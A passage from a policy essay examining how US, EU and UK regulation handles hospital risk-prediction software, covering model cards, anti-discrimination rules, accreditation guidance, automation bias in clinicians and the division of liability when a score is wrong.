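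ONC's argument about bedside clinicians is convincing. Its argument from missing evidence is weaker, because the disclosures had existed for less than a year when it made the proposal, and a committee that rejects a tool after reading the vendor's document would rarely announce it. But supporters of the cards have not produced an example of a hospital that used a card to avoid a bad model.

The cards would have exposed only some of the faults described in earlier sections. A buyer of Epic's first sepsis model could have learned from a full card that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records and used antibiotic orders as an input. The buyer could not have learned from any card how poorly the model would perform at Michigan.

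The government expects the whole rule to save $108 million a year, or about $18,000 for each of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals, and only part of that comes from the model cards. The savings go first to vendors, while each hospital will now have to ask separately for information that a vendor could provide once for all its customers. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 items into purchase contracts and requiring them again with each update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital that gets the model as part of its record system has little bargaining power.

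### The anti-discrimination rule and the Joint Commission

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. That rule, issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal health money from discriminating through decision tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

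The rule requires hospitals to start their search with a model's inputs, but bias can come from the outcome the model is trained to predict. The care-management score used age and sex but not race. A hospital would have had to review it because it used age and sex, but a reviewer who looked only at those inputs would have found nothing wrong. The rule also does not cover models that perform equally badly for everyone.

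The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, test tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality after launch, train staff, protect data, and tell patients about AI where appropriate. It also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which would help fill the gap in central reporting that Pew identified. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

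### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU relies less on clinicians' ability to check the software's reasoning. Under its Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must normally assess software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions before it is sold, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in such devices, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It also requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign trained people to that oversight and monitor the system in use. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year.

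In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates risk-prediction software as a medical device, but much of it falls into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare that they comply without an outside assessment. The government plans to move more software into higher classes. The National Health Service in England has separate safety standards for manufacturers and for the organisations that use their products. Before switching the software on, a hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and show how it has reduced them. American hospitals have no general federal duty to do this.

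### Can clinicians catch what they can see?

The FDA's fourth condition rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too much, but in the experiments with deliberately wrong predictions, explanations rarely helped clinicians notice the errors. ONC's reason for dropping model cards was that clinicians seldom have time to use such information, which also counts against the assumption. The two policies do not strictly conflict, because a model card describes the software in general, while the FDA's condition is about the basis of a particular recommendation. But clinicians need time and some technical knowledge to use either.

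Offering several options may not help either. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA preferred software that gave clinicians a list to choose from, partly to discourage them from accepting advice automatically. But in the small experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists given a list followed wrong advice more often than those given one diagnosis. That result gives little reason to regret the FDA's change on this point.

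Whether a doctor's review catches a fault also depends on the kind of fault. She can tell that an alert went off because of the antibiotics she ordered, but one patient's screen won't show her that the model doubles every risk, predicts cost instead of illness, or gives lower scores across the clinic because blood tests are missing. Finding those faults requires comparing many predictions with what happened. An exemption that relies on bedside review therefore leaves the hospital to find them, and none of the American rules described here requires the hospital to check a model's accuracy this way before switching it on.

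### Who is responsible when a score is wrong

Three quarters of hospitals reported in the federal survey that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing the work makes sense because a data scientist can check calibration and a nurse can say whether the alerts are usable. But it becomes dangerous if each group assumes another has the authority to turn the model off.

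Vendors have tended to hold their customers responsible, as Optum and Epic did when researchers criticised their scores. Both companies were partly right, but in each case the vendor chose the outcome label, and hospitals could not easily see its effects.

Under American malpractice law, courts generally ask whether a clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have. A clinician can therefore be liable for following a wrong score or for overriding a right one. A hospital can be liable for choosing or maintaining a system carelessly, and a vendor for a defective product, though contracts often shift the cost between them. The FDA exemption strengthens the case for blaming the clinician, because it rests on the assumption that she does not rely primarily on the software. That is hard on a nurse whose hospital orders her to act on every alert, or a doctor who cannot know that the model has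 drifted.

It would be fairer to match responsibility to what each party can control. The vendor chooses the training data and the label, the hospital chooses the threshold and the required response, and the clinician can compare the alert with the patient's condition. To assign responsibility this way after something goes wrong, the hospital needs a record of which version of the model was running, what the score was, what staff saw, and why they accepted or rejected the score.

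Such records can also reveal faults that nobody has complained about. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the share to 84%, so the reviewers overturned more than half of the software's non-approvals. The pilot concerns payment rather than a patient's risk, but a hospital could make the same calculation for its alerts by recording each override and checking later whether the alert or the clinician was correct.
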